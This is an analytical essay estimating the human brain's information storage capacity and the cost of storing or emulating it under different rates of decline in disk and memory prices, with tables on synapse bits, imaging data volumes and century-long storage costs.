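Landauer analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, the experimenters tested them, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, so Landauer could subtract what an intelligent person would have gotten right by guessing.

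A simplified example shows how test scores turn into bits. Someone who guesses on true/false questions gets half of them right and has retained nothing, while a perfect score means one bit per question. If a person gets a fraction p right, the number of bits per question is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Readers who would answer 89% of two-choice questions correctly have retained half a bit per question. If a passage takes a minute to read and could support 240 independent questions, they have retained 120 bits, or two bits per second of reading.

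Landauer found a rate of nearly two bits per second for every kind of material. Someone awake 16 hours a day for 70 years has about 1.5 billion waking seconds, so that rate gives 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 MB. Merkle puts the total at "somewhat over" a billion bits. The roadmap lists Landauer's figure as 1.5 billion, or 1 billion after forgetting. These differences hardly matter, because the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. A billion bits is 125 MB, about three times the capacity of the 40 MB drive in Radio Shack's 1989 catalogue.

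Merkle points out that the estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Subtracting the scores of people who had not seen the material also removes whatever both groups already had, including the ability to see and understand language. The result is therefore closer to the amount a person memorizes over a lifetime than to the total information in the brain.

### How much one synapse can store

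Most other estimates multiply the number of synapses by the number of bits each can store. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another, and experience makes it stronger or weaker. Two distinguishable strengths would let a synapse store one bit, and 26 would let it store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

The figure of 26 comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* by Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015). They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometer block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. The block contained 287 complete spines, the small knobs on a neuron's branches where most of these synapses sit. A synapse with a larger spine head is stronger, so the head's volume can be used to estimate the synapse's strength.

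Sometimes the same incoming fiber forms two synapses on the same branch. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so they should be the same size if the brain sets synaptic strength precisely. Bartol and colleagues found ten such pairs in the block and added seven from two other rats. Within a typical pair, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was only 8.3%. When one fiber formed synapses on different branches, the coefficient was 39%, and the sizes were no more alike than those of random pairs.

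The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The number of distinguishable sizes in that range is

N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) = 26.3

The value 1.015 sets the spacing at which an ideal observer can tell two sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. Each size is about 17% larger than the one before. A threshold of 76% would give 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

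Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analyzed the same block of tissue again. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume and put them into bins, starting a new bin whenever the next spine differed from the smallest one in the bin by more than the members of a typical pair differ from each other. This gave 24 bins. They then calculated the Shannon entropy, the average information in learning which bin a spine belongs to:

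H = Σ pᵢ log₂ (1 / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of spines in bin i. The result was 4.1 bits, with a standard error of 0.39. If all 24 sizes were equally common, it would be 4.6 bits.

The two results agree partly because two changes in method offset each other. Samavat and colleagues put the variation within pairs at 12%, not 8.3%, which would have reduced the earlier count from 26 sizes to 19. The two percentages differ by a factor of about the square root of two, as they would if the earlier paper had divided by N instead of N − 1 when calculating the standard deviation of each pair. But the new analysis covered all the spines, whose volumes varied 163-fold, and this wider range increased the count.

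The new method is less sensitive to extreme values. Adding one unusually large spine from an older study raises its count from 24 to 25, but raises the old method's count from 26 to 39. The evidence is still limited, since the 12% comes from only ten pairs in one part of one rat's brain.

Other methods give lower figures. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals and brain regions, with 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in rat hippocampus. The roadmap cites theoretical results of just under 1 bit for some model networks and 0.25 bits for Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum.

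### From one synapse to a whole brain

Nobody has a precise count of the brain's synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The best count is for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 164 trillion, give or take 17%. The table multiplies these counts by several estimates of bits per synapse and divides by eight to get bytes.

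| Bits per synapse | 100 trillion synapses | 164 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (roughly the limit in some model networks) | 13 TB | 21 TB | 125 TB |
| 2.7 (lower estimate for rat hippocampus) | 34 TB | 55 TB | 338 TB |
| 4.1 (Samavat and colleagues) | 51 TB | 84 TB | 513 TB |
| 4.7 (Bartol and colleagues) | 59 TB | 96 TB | 588 TB |
| 8 (one byte) | 100 TB | 164 TB | 1,000 TB |

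Many news reports on the 2015 paper said that the brain can hold a petabyte, or 1,000 TB. Popular Science's *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought* traces the figure to a press release. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* gives it as "around a quadrillion bytes" and puts the number of synapses at about 100 trillion. But at 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses hold only 59 TB. A petabyte would take 1,700 trillion synapses, far more than even the highest count. The highest count does give a petabyte if each synapse holds a full byte, so the figure in the press release may have been rounded up.

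Popular Science also mentions a neuroscientist who thought the capacity might be three to five petabytes. Multiplying the highest synapse count by 4.7 bits gives 4.7 petabits, not petabytes, so that estimate may come from confusing bits with bytes.

The claim of a tenfold increase is doubtful too. According to the Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*, scientists had previously assumed one to two bits per synapse in the hippocampus. An increase to 4.7 bits multiplies the capacity by 2.4 to 4.7. The estimated number of distinguishable synapse sizes did rise about tenfold, to 26, from between two and four, but capacity grows with the logarithm of that number.

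### How AI Impacts reached 10 to 100 TB

AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* relies on a 2012 article by the writer Forrest Wickman, who reported that most computational neuroscientists put the brain's capacity at between 10 and 100 TB. Guesses ranged from 1 TB to 2,500 TB. Wickman explained that the usual calculation multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and one byte per connection, which gives 100 TB.

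AI Impacts estimated that the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses, which would hold 180 to 320 TB at one byte each. It did not adopt that figure because it could not tell whether the neuroscientists disagreed about the number of synapses or about how much each one stores. It kept 10 to 100 TB as the common view among experts and multiplied that range by a price per terabyte. The 10 to 100 TB range therefore comes from a secondhand report of expert opinion rather than a measurement.

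AI Impacts (2015) published the estimate in July, four months before the paper by Bartol and colleagues appeared. The newer measurements support the top of the range better than the bottom. At 2.7 to 4.7 bits per synapse, AI Impacts' synapse count gives 61 to 188 TB. A total as low as 10 TB would require the average synapse to store less than half a bit.

### Capacity and stored information

All these products are estimates of capacity, and a brain may use much less of it. AI Impacts notes that some synapses may not store information and that synapses do not seem to be independent. If two synapses always have the same strength, the second adds no information. The paired synapses in the rat hippocampus match so closely in size that a pair holds little more information than one synapse.

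Reading out the information is also difficult. Bartol and colleagues calculate that if a synapse responds to only one signal in ten, it takes about 1,300 signals, or 22 minutes at one signal per second, to average out the randomness to within 8.3%. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes a related distinction between what an ideal observer could learn by inspecting every synapse and what a network can store and safely retrieve through its own activity.

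No established theory converts one quantity into the other. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) says that researchers had a well-developed theory of the information in neurons' firing but no framework for the information in their connections. It proposes one for simple model networks, which is still far from measuring a real brain.

This may explain much of the gap between the synapse estimates and Landauer's. Landauer's billion bits, spread over 100 trillion synapses, come to one bit per 100,000 synapses. Merkle thought the brain was highly redundant and that many synapses might contribute nothing to memory. Many others presumably store skills or support vision, movement and language, none of which Landauer's tests measured.

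### What a computer would need to imitate a brain

An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its behavior. Synaptic strengths are useless for this without a record of which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, nearly eight times the 4.7 bits needed for a synapse's strength. A compact format could reduce this somewhat, since neurons connect mostly to certain others.

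*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, allows about 100 bits per synapse to record its connections, strength, type and position. For 170 trillion synapses, the total is 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2 petabytes. The figure per synapse is a rough allowance, not a measurement, but the total is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists how much storage an emulation would need at different levels of detail.

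| Level of detail | What the computer stores | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10 trillion connections, 5 bytes each | 50 TB |
| Individual neurons that fire | 1,000 trillion connections, 8 bytes each | 8,000 TB |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 1,000 trillion parts, 10 bytes each | 10,000 TB |
| Small molecules in each part | 10,000 trillion parts, 100 bytes each | 1 million TB |
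| States and locations of proteins | 10,000 trillion parts, 100,000 bytes each | 1 billion TB |
| Every molecule separately | 10²⁵ molecules, 31 bytes each | 310 trillion TB |

The 8,000 TB figure for individual neurons is based on the highest synapse count. At 8 bytes per synapse, 164 trillion synapses would take 1,300 TB. Four of the 8 bytes identify the connection, but four bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, so giving every neuron in the brain its own number would take five bytes.

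The main uncertainty is which level of detail is enough to emulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question and say the importance of particular proteins, chemical signals and non-neuronal cells is still poorly understood. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation might be possible by mid-century if the electrical level was enough. An emulation that had to track proteins would need about 100,000 times as much storage.

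Recent estimates for running an emulation are close to the simpler levels. On their report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues put the memory for a human-scale simulation at 1 to 3 petabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives 3 to 5 petabytes, which includes variables that control how synapses change. It points out that most existing models omit those changes, so an emulation built that way could not learn or form new memories. A computer would have to hold this data in fast working memory while the emulation ran, so hard drives would be enough only to store a copy.

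### Images of a whole brain

Emulating a particular person would first require mapping that person's brain, and the images would take up far more space than the map. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published 1.4 petabytes of electron microscope images of about one cubic millimeter of human cortex, removed from a patient during epilepsy surgery. Software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in the images, or more than 9 MB of images per synapse.

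A human brain has a volume of 1.0 to 1.4 million cubic millimeters. The sample measured 1.05 cubic millimeters, so images of a whole brain at the same resolution would take up 1.3 to 1.9 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

Zanichelli and colleagues get a slightly larger figure by counting voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. If each voxel is a cube 10 nanometers on a side, a cubic millimeter contains 10¹⁵ of them. At two bytes per voxel, a whole brain requires 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The report's website gives half as much, 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, evidently because that figure uses one byte per voxel. By comparison, all the hard drives shipped in 2023 had a total capacity of 0.83 zettabytes.

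Coarser images, with voxels 25 nanometers on a side, would reduce the total to between 128 and 180 exabytes because each voxel has almost 16 times the volume. But connectomics researchers, who map the brain's wiring, usually say they need a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometers to see synapses properly.

Compression would save even more. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that shrinks such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes to 16 to 22 exabytes. They estimate that a human connectome, the complete wiring diagram, would need from 1 petabyte to 100 exabytes of storage, plus two or three times as much for backups. The 1-petabyte figure can't be for images compressed this way, because even the 25-nanometer set would take up an exabyte. It is plausible only if researchers extract the wiring and delete the images, which Zanichelli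 and colleagues advise against for early scans because nobody yet knows which details matter.

Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has. Those molecules help determine how strongly the synapse responds. Labeling molecules with dyes could supply some of this information, but each additional color adds another full set of images. The images also show a single moment after death, so they do not record how the synapses had been changing.

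The table gives one representative size for each kind of estimate. The largest is 16 trillion times the smallest.

| Size | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB | What a person learns in a lifetime and can still recognize, from Landauer's tests | Skills, and the abilities needed to use the memories |
| 100 TB | The strengths of about 170 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each; also the top of AI Impacts' range | Which neurons the synapses connect, and anything stored outside synapses |
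| 2 petabytes (2,000 TB) | A wiring diagram with the strength, type and position of every synapse | Most of the chemistry inside neurons, and the rules by which synapses change |
| 2 zettabytes (2 billion TB) | Uncompressed electron microscope images of a whole brain at 10 nanometers | Most molecular detail, and all change over time |

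## The cost of storing brain-scale information at different rates of decline

### AI Impacts' calculation

AI Impacts multiplied its range of 10 to 100 TB, which it took from a journalist's account of expert opinion, by the $30 per terabyte that cheap hard drives cost in 2015. Enough disk to hold the contents of a human brain therefore cost $300 to $3,000. To express this as a running cost, AI Impacts supposed that the owner would replace the drives every five years, or 43,800 hours:

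$300 / 43,800 = $0.007 per hour

$3,000 / 43,800 = $0.07 per hour

The figures omit electricity, backup copies and the computer the drives plug into. AI Impacts still used the $30 price when it last updated the page in September 2017. That was reasonable, since Backblaze had paid $28 that January.

For comparison, AI Impacts estimated that hardware to do the brain's computation would cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour. It measured computation in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. It put the brain at 18,000 to 640,000 billion TEPS and the price at 26 cents per hour for each billion, including electricity. Storage would therefore cost between about one seventy-thousandth as much as computation (the highest storage estimate divided by the lowest computing estimate) and one 24-millionth as much (the lowest divided by the highest),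 which AI Impacts rounds to a twenty-millionth.

Storage is a much less trivial expense if the lowest estimates of the brain's computation are right. In a post on AI Impacts' blog, Grace (2015) priced several estimates stated in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second, at anywhere from $3 per hour to $1 trillion per hour. At $3 per hour, storage would have added between 0.2% and 2% to the cost of computation.

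### The same storage in 2026

Because of the shortage that began in 2025, enough disk space to store a brain's worth of information again costs roughly what it did when AI Impacts wrote.

| Price used | Per TB | 10 TB | 100 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, July 2015 | $30.00 | $300 | $3,000 |
| Backblaze, November 2022 | $14.40 | $144 | $1,440 |
| Kretzschmar's cheapest external drives, October 2023 | $11.11 | $111 | $1,111 |
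| Seagate's average, third quarter of 2026 | $19 | $190 | $1,900 |
| 30 TB data center drive, August 2026 | $40.50 | $405 | $4,050 |
| 20 TB external drive, November 2026 | $27.50 | $275 | $2,750 |
| Refurbished 20 TB data center drive, November 2026 | $29.45 | $295 | $2,945 |

Five of the 20 TB external drives that Kretzschmar priced hold 100 TB. They cost $1,250 in November 2024 and $2,750 two years later. If inflation averaged 3% a year, $2,750 in 2026 is about a third less in real terms than $3,000 in 2015, which is a small decline for eleven years.

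Buying used drives no longer avoids the problem. In August 2024, Kretzschmar bought four recertified 14 TB drives for $9.46 per terabyte. By November 2026, the same reseller had raised its prices on comparable drives by 58% to 218% and had sold out of three of the four models Kretzschmar checked.

Computing has become much cheaper over the same period. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, would rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the spot price, if it could run a human-level software engineer. The spot price is therefore about $16,700 a year, or $1.90 an hour. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at low precision, so Grace's estimates can be repriced at this rate.

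| Estimate of the brain's computation | FLOPS | Cost per hour, 2015 | Cost per hour, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | $0.06 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | $1,900 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | $1 billion | $19 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, small molecules in each part | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | $19 billion |
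| *For comparison: 100 TB of disk* | – | $0.07 | $0.06 |

Computing costs fell about 50-fold, or roughly 30% a year, while the retail price of disk fell 8% in total. Less precise arithmetic accounts for part of the fall in computing costs, but far too little to explain the difference between the two technologies. On Moravec's estimate, the cost of 100 TB of disk has risen from about 2% of the cost of computation to slightly more than 100%. On every other estimate in the table, the cost of storage is still negligible, or nearly so, compared with that of computation.

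If a program could do the work of a human-level engineer on one H100, 10 to 100 TB of disk would add 0.3% to 3% to the cost of renting the chip. However, the program would have to fit mostly within the chip's 80 GB of memory, so a copy would take up about $2 worth of disk space, much less than AI Impacts had in mind.

### What the slowdown changed

If prices had fallen at AI Impacts' long-run rate, tenfold every 4.6 years, a terabyte that cost $30 in July 2015 would have cost about $0.75 by November 2022. Backblaze was paying $14.40, or 19 times as much. At the lower price, storing 100 TB, the top of AI Impacts' range for the brain's storage capacity, would have cost $75 instead of $1,440.

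At the old rate of decline, storage would have cost 10 cents per terabyte by November 2026, or $10 for 100 TB. The actual retail cost of 100 TB was $2,750, about 270 times as much. The shortage accounts for a factor of 2.2, which is how much the price of Kretzschmar's external drive rose after November 2024. The remaining factor of about 120 comes from the slower decline in the years before that.

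At 10 cents per terabyte, a 20 TB drive would sell for $2, less than the cost of its case and motor. To keep prices falling at the pre-2011 rate, manufacturers would have had to sell a petabyte drive for about $100.

But the slowdown makes little difference in dollars to anyone storing a single brain at this scale. As of November 2022, it had added less than $1,400 to the cost of 100 TB. On the TEPS estimate, computation for the same brain would have cost more than three times that amount per hour in 2015.

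### Cost by data size and rate of decline

The next table shows what each amount of disk would cost after ten years at three rates of price decline, starting from $16 per terabyte, the industry average that Lauhoff and Shahidi give for 2024. The rates are zero, the 14% a year that they measured from 2012 to 2024, and AI Impacts' 39.4%.

| What is stored | Size | No decline | 14% a year | 39.4% a year |
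|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a person remembers (Landauer) | 125 MB | $0.002 | under $0.001 | under $0.001 |
| Bottom of AI Impacts' range | 10 TB | $160 | $35 | $1 |
| Top of AI Impacts' range | 100 TB | $1,600 | $350 | $11 |
| Wiring diagram of a human brain | 2,000 TB | $32,000 | $7,100 | $210 |
| Images of a mouse brain | 700,000 TB | $11 million | $2.5 million | $75,000 |
| Compressed images of a human brain | 13 million TB | $210 million | $47 million | $1.4 million |
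| Uncompressed images of a human brain | 1.7 billion TB | $27 billion | $6.0 billion | $180 million |

After ten years, a terabyte costs $3.54 at the slower rate of decline and 11 cents at the faster one. The difference is about $3.40 per terabyte, which adds up to $1 million only at roughly 300,000 TB. If prices did not fall at all, a terabyte would cost about $16 more than at the faster rate, and the difference would reach $1 million at about 63,000 TB.

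### Images of a whole human brain

The largest size in the table, 1.7 billion TB, scales up the cubic-millimeter sample in Shapson-Coe, Schalek and colleagues' *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024) to a whole brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters. At $16 per terabyte the disks would cost about $27 billion. To find when they would cost $100 million, divide the logarithm of the required fall by the logarithm of the yearly one:

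ln(27,200 / 100) / −ln(1 − 0.394) = 5.61 / 0.50 = 11 years

ln(27,200 / 100) / −ln(1 − 0.14) = 5.61 / 0.15 = 37 years

Starting from 2024, the cost of the disks would fall to that level in about 2035 at the faster rate of decline, in about 2061 at the slower rate, and never if prices stayed flat.

Published estimates of the cost of storing images of a whole brain differ by a factor of 22. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) puts it at $2.26 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Full scan of 1 cubic millimeter of brain tissue* puts it at $50 billion, in a data center covering 140 acres. Most of the difference comes from the amount of data. Collins and colleagues assumed coarser images, with voxels 18 nanometers on a side and one byte each, which come to 205.7 exabytes instead of 1,600. They also used a price of $11 per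 terabyte, while the Tom's Hardware estimate works out to $31.

Nobody could buy this much storage at the market price. All the hard drives shipped in 2024 held 1,230 exabytes, according to Lauhoff and Shahidi, so the images would fill about 17 months of the world's output. Shipments would have to reach 17,000 exabytes a year for the images to take up only a tenth of annual output. That would take about 12 years if shipments grew 25% a year, the rate at which Seagate plans to increase its nearline capacity, but about 28 years at the 10% a year that the industry averaged from 2012 to 2024.

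The rate of decline also determines whether disks would be a large part of the cost of such a project. Collins and colleagues list an electron microscope that costs $500,000 and is projected to image 0.3 cubic millimeters a month. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 33,000 of them, which would cost $17 billion. Disks bought at the 2024 price would cost more than the microscopes. If microscope prices stayed the same, disks would cost about a third as much as the microscopes after ten years of 14% annual declines, and about 1% as much after ten years of declines at the old rate.

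Collins and colleagues expect a large project to compress its images as they come in, so that it never has to store the full set. The 128-fold compression that Zanichelli and colleagues cite would lower the cost of the disks from $27 billion to about $210 million. Better compression is worth more when prices fall slowly, because prices would take almost ten years to fall that far at 39.4% a year and 32 years at 14%.

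Storage is already affordable for a mouse brain, which has a volume of about 500 cubic millimeters. Collins and colleagues put the cost of storing their coarser images at $942,700. Even at the resolution of the human sample, the disks would cost about $11 million, compared with $100 million for enough microscopes to image the brain in eight months.

### Paying once to keep data for a century

All these figures are for one set of drives, which will wear out and need replacing. In 2012, Rosenthal used data from Backblaze and the San Diego Supercomputer Center to model the cost of keeping a fixed amount of data for 100 years. The model calculates the present value of everything the owner will spend, which is the amount that would cover all the bills if invested today. Rosenthal found that this amount was low and hardly depended on the exact rate when prices fell 30% to 40% a year, but rose rapidly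 as the rate of decline dropped below about 20%.

A simplified version that counts only the drives gives the same pattern. Suppose the owner spends P on a first set of drives and replaces them every five years, making 20 purchases in a century. If the price per terabyte falls at the Kryder rate k and savings earn interest at a rate r, each purchase costs a fraction x of the previous one in present value:

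x = ((1 − k) / (1 + r))⁵

total = P × (1 + x + x² + … + x¹⁹)

The table uses an interest rate of 3%. The last column applies the result to the uncompressed images of a human brain, for which the first purchase of storage costs $27 billion.

| Kryder rate | Price of the second set, relative to the first | Total for a century, relative to the first purchase | Human brain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.4% | 8% | 1.08 | $29 billion |
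| 30% | 17% | 1.17 | $32 billion |
| 20% | 33% | 1.39 | $38 billion |
| 14% | 47% | 1.68 | $46 billion |
| 10% | 59% | 2.04 | $55 billion |
| 5% | 77% | 3.01 | $82 billion |
| 0% | 100% | 6.90 | $188 billion |

At the old rate, all 19 replacements together add only 8% to the cost of the first set of drives, so it barely matters whether prices fall by 30% or 40% a year. When prices fall slowly, each replacement costs nearly as much as the one before, and these costs continue for decades. Slowing the annual decline from 40% to 20% raises the total by about 30%, while slowing it from 5% to zero more than doubles the total.

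Rosenthal's model also includes running costs, which make the curve steeper. If capacity per drive grows as prices fall, each new set needs fewer drives, so it takes up less space and uses less power. Even at a Kryder rate of 10%, the same data takes up about a third of the space after ten years. If drives stop improving, the owner pays for the original amount of space and power for the whole century.

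Longer-lived drives could offset some of the added cost of slower price declines. Rosenthal pointed out that manufacturers designed drives to last five years because customers would have replaced them by then to save money. When prices fall slowly, customers have less reason to replace drives that soon. In the simplified model, if prices fall 14% a year, extending drive life from five to ten years cuts the total cost from 1.68 to 1.20 times the first purchase. That is close to the total for five-year drives when prices fall 28% a year. Rosenthal doubted that manufacturers would be keen to make longer-lived drives, since they would sell fewer of them.

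How fast prices fall matters more for a growing collection than for a fixed one. Rosenthal describes a service whose data grows 25% a year while drive prices fall 15% a year and drives last five years. He estimates that it would spend about seven times its first purchase on drives over ten years. Adding up each year's purchases at that year's price gives about five times. If prices fell 39.4% a year, the same sum would give 1.7 times.

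The yearly cost of storing a growing collection stays level only if prices fall fast enough to offset the growth. If the data grows 25% a year, prices must fall 20% a year, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. A laboratory whose brain-imaging data grew at that rate would see its storage bill keep rising if prices fell only 14% a year.

### Disk and fast memory

A hard drive can hold a copy of a brain emulation but is far too slow to run it. An emulation would have to update the state of its neurons and synapses many times a second, and a drive's arm has to move from track to track to reach the data. AI Impacts says that its figure covers only secondary memory, such as hard drives, and not primary memory, such as DRAM.

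Flash is faster than disk but slower than DRAM, and it costs far more than disk. Tom's Hardware priced a 30 TB solid-state drive at $22,600 in August 2026, or about $750 per terabyte. Storing a 2-petabyte wiring diagram on such drives would cost $1.5 million, compared with $81,000 on hard drives at that month's price.

The fastest memory, the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, has no public price. It is made of stacked DRAM chips, and according to Stanford's price list, only the makers of AI chips can buy it, under confidential contracts. The rent for an H100, which has 80 GB of this memory, gives a rough idea of what it costs to use. Zanichelli and colleagues allow for 1 to 3 petabytes to simulate a human brain. That would take 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, which would rent for $24,000 to $71,000 an hour. Hard drives of the same capacity would cost $0.63 to $1.88 an hour, at $27.50 per terabyte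 spread over five years.

Even the smaller number of chips could perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second, more than ten times what Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for a network of spiking neurons. The machine would need that many chips mainly to hold the data. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that memory capacity and the speed of the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does. A computer built for the purpose could pair each processor with more, cheaper memory, so an estimate based on H100 rent is probably too high. But the price of disk is only a very loose lower bound on the cost of memory for a working system.

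A slower decline in fast memory prices would therefore matter much more to anyone hoping to run an emulation. The decline in DRAM prices has already slowed. In AI Impacts' figures, a tenfold fall took about 5 years in the long run but would take roughly 14 at the rate since 2010. If the rent for the chips falls in step with DRAM prices, it would take about 12 years at the long-run rate, or 33 at the recent one, to drop from $24,000 an hour to $100, Grace's benchmark for an expensive human worker.

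### Where a stall in disk prices matters

For one person's memories, synaptic strengths or wiring diagram, a stall in disk prices hardly matters. If prices stopped falling, storing a 2-petabyte wiring diagram ten years from now would cost about $32,000 more than if they had kept falling at the old rate. That is roughly the cost of renting enough memory to run the emulation for about an hour. Uncertainty about which details an emulation needs affects the estimated storage cost far more than any plausible rate of price decline.

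A stall in the decline of storage prices begins to matter at around a hundred thousand terabytes, where it adds a million dollars or more to the cost. That would still be a minor expense in imaging a mouse brain. For a human brain, the rate of decline could determine whether anyone keeps the uncompressed images. Over ten years, the cost of storing them would fall to $180 million at the old rate or $6 billion at 14% a year, and would not fall at all if prices stalled.

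One emulation would be cheap to store at any of these prices, but wiring diagrams for a million people would take 2 billion TB, more than the uncompressed images of one brain, and would cost $32 billion to store at $16 per terabyte. An archive of that size would depend on the price of disk as much as an imaging project does.
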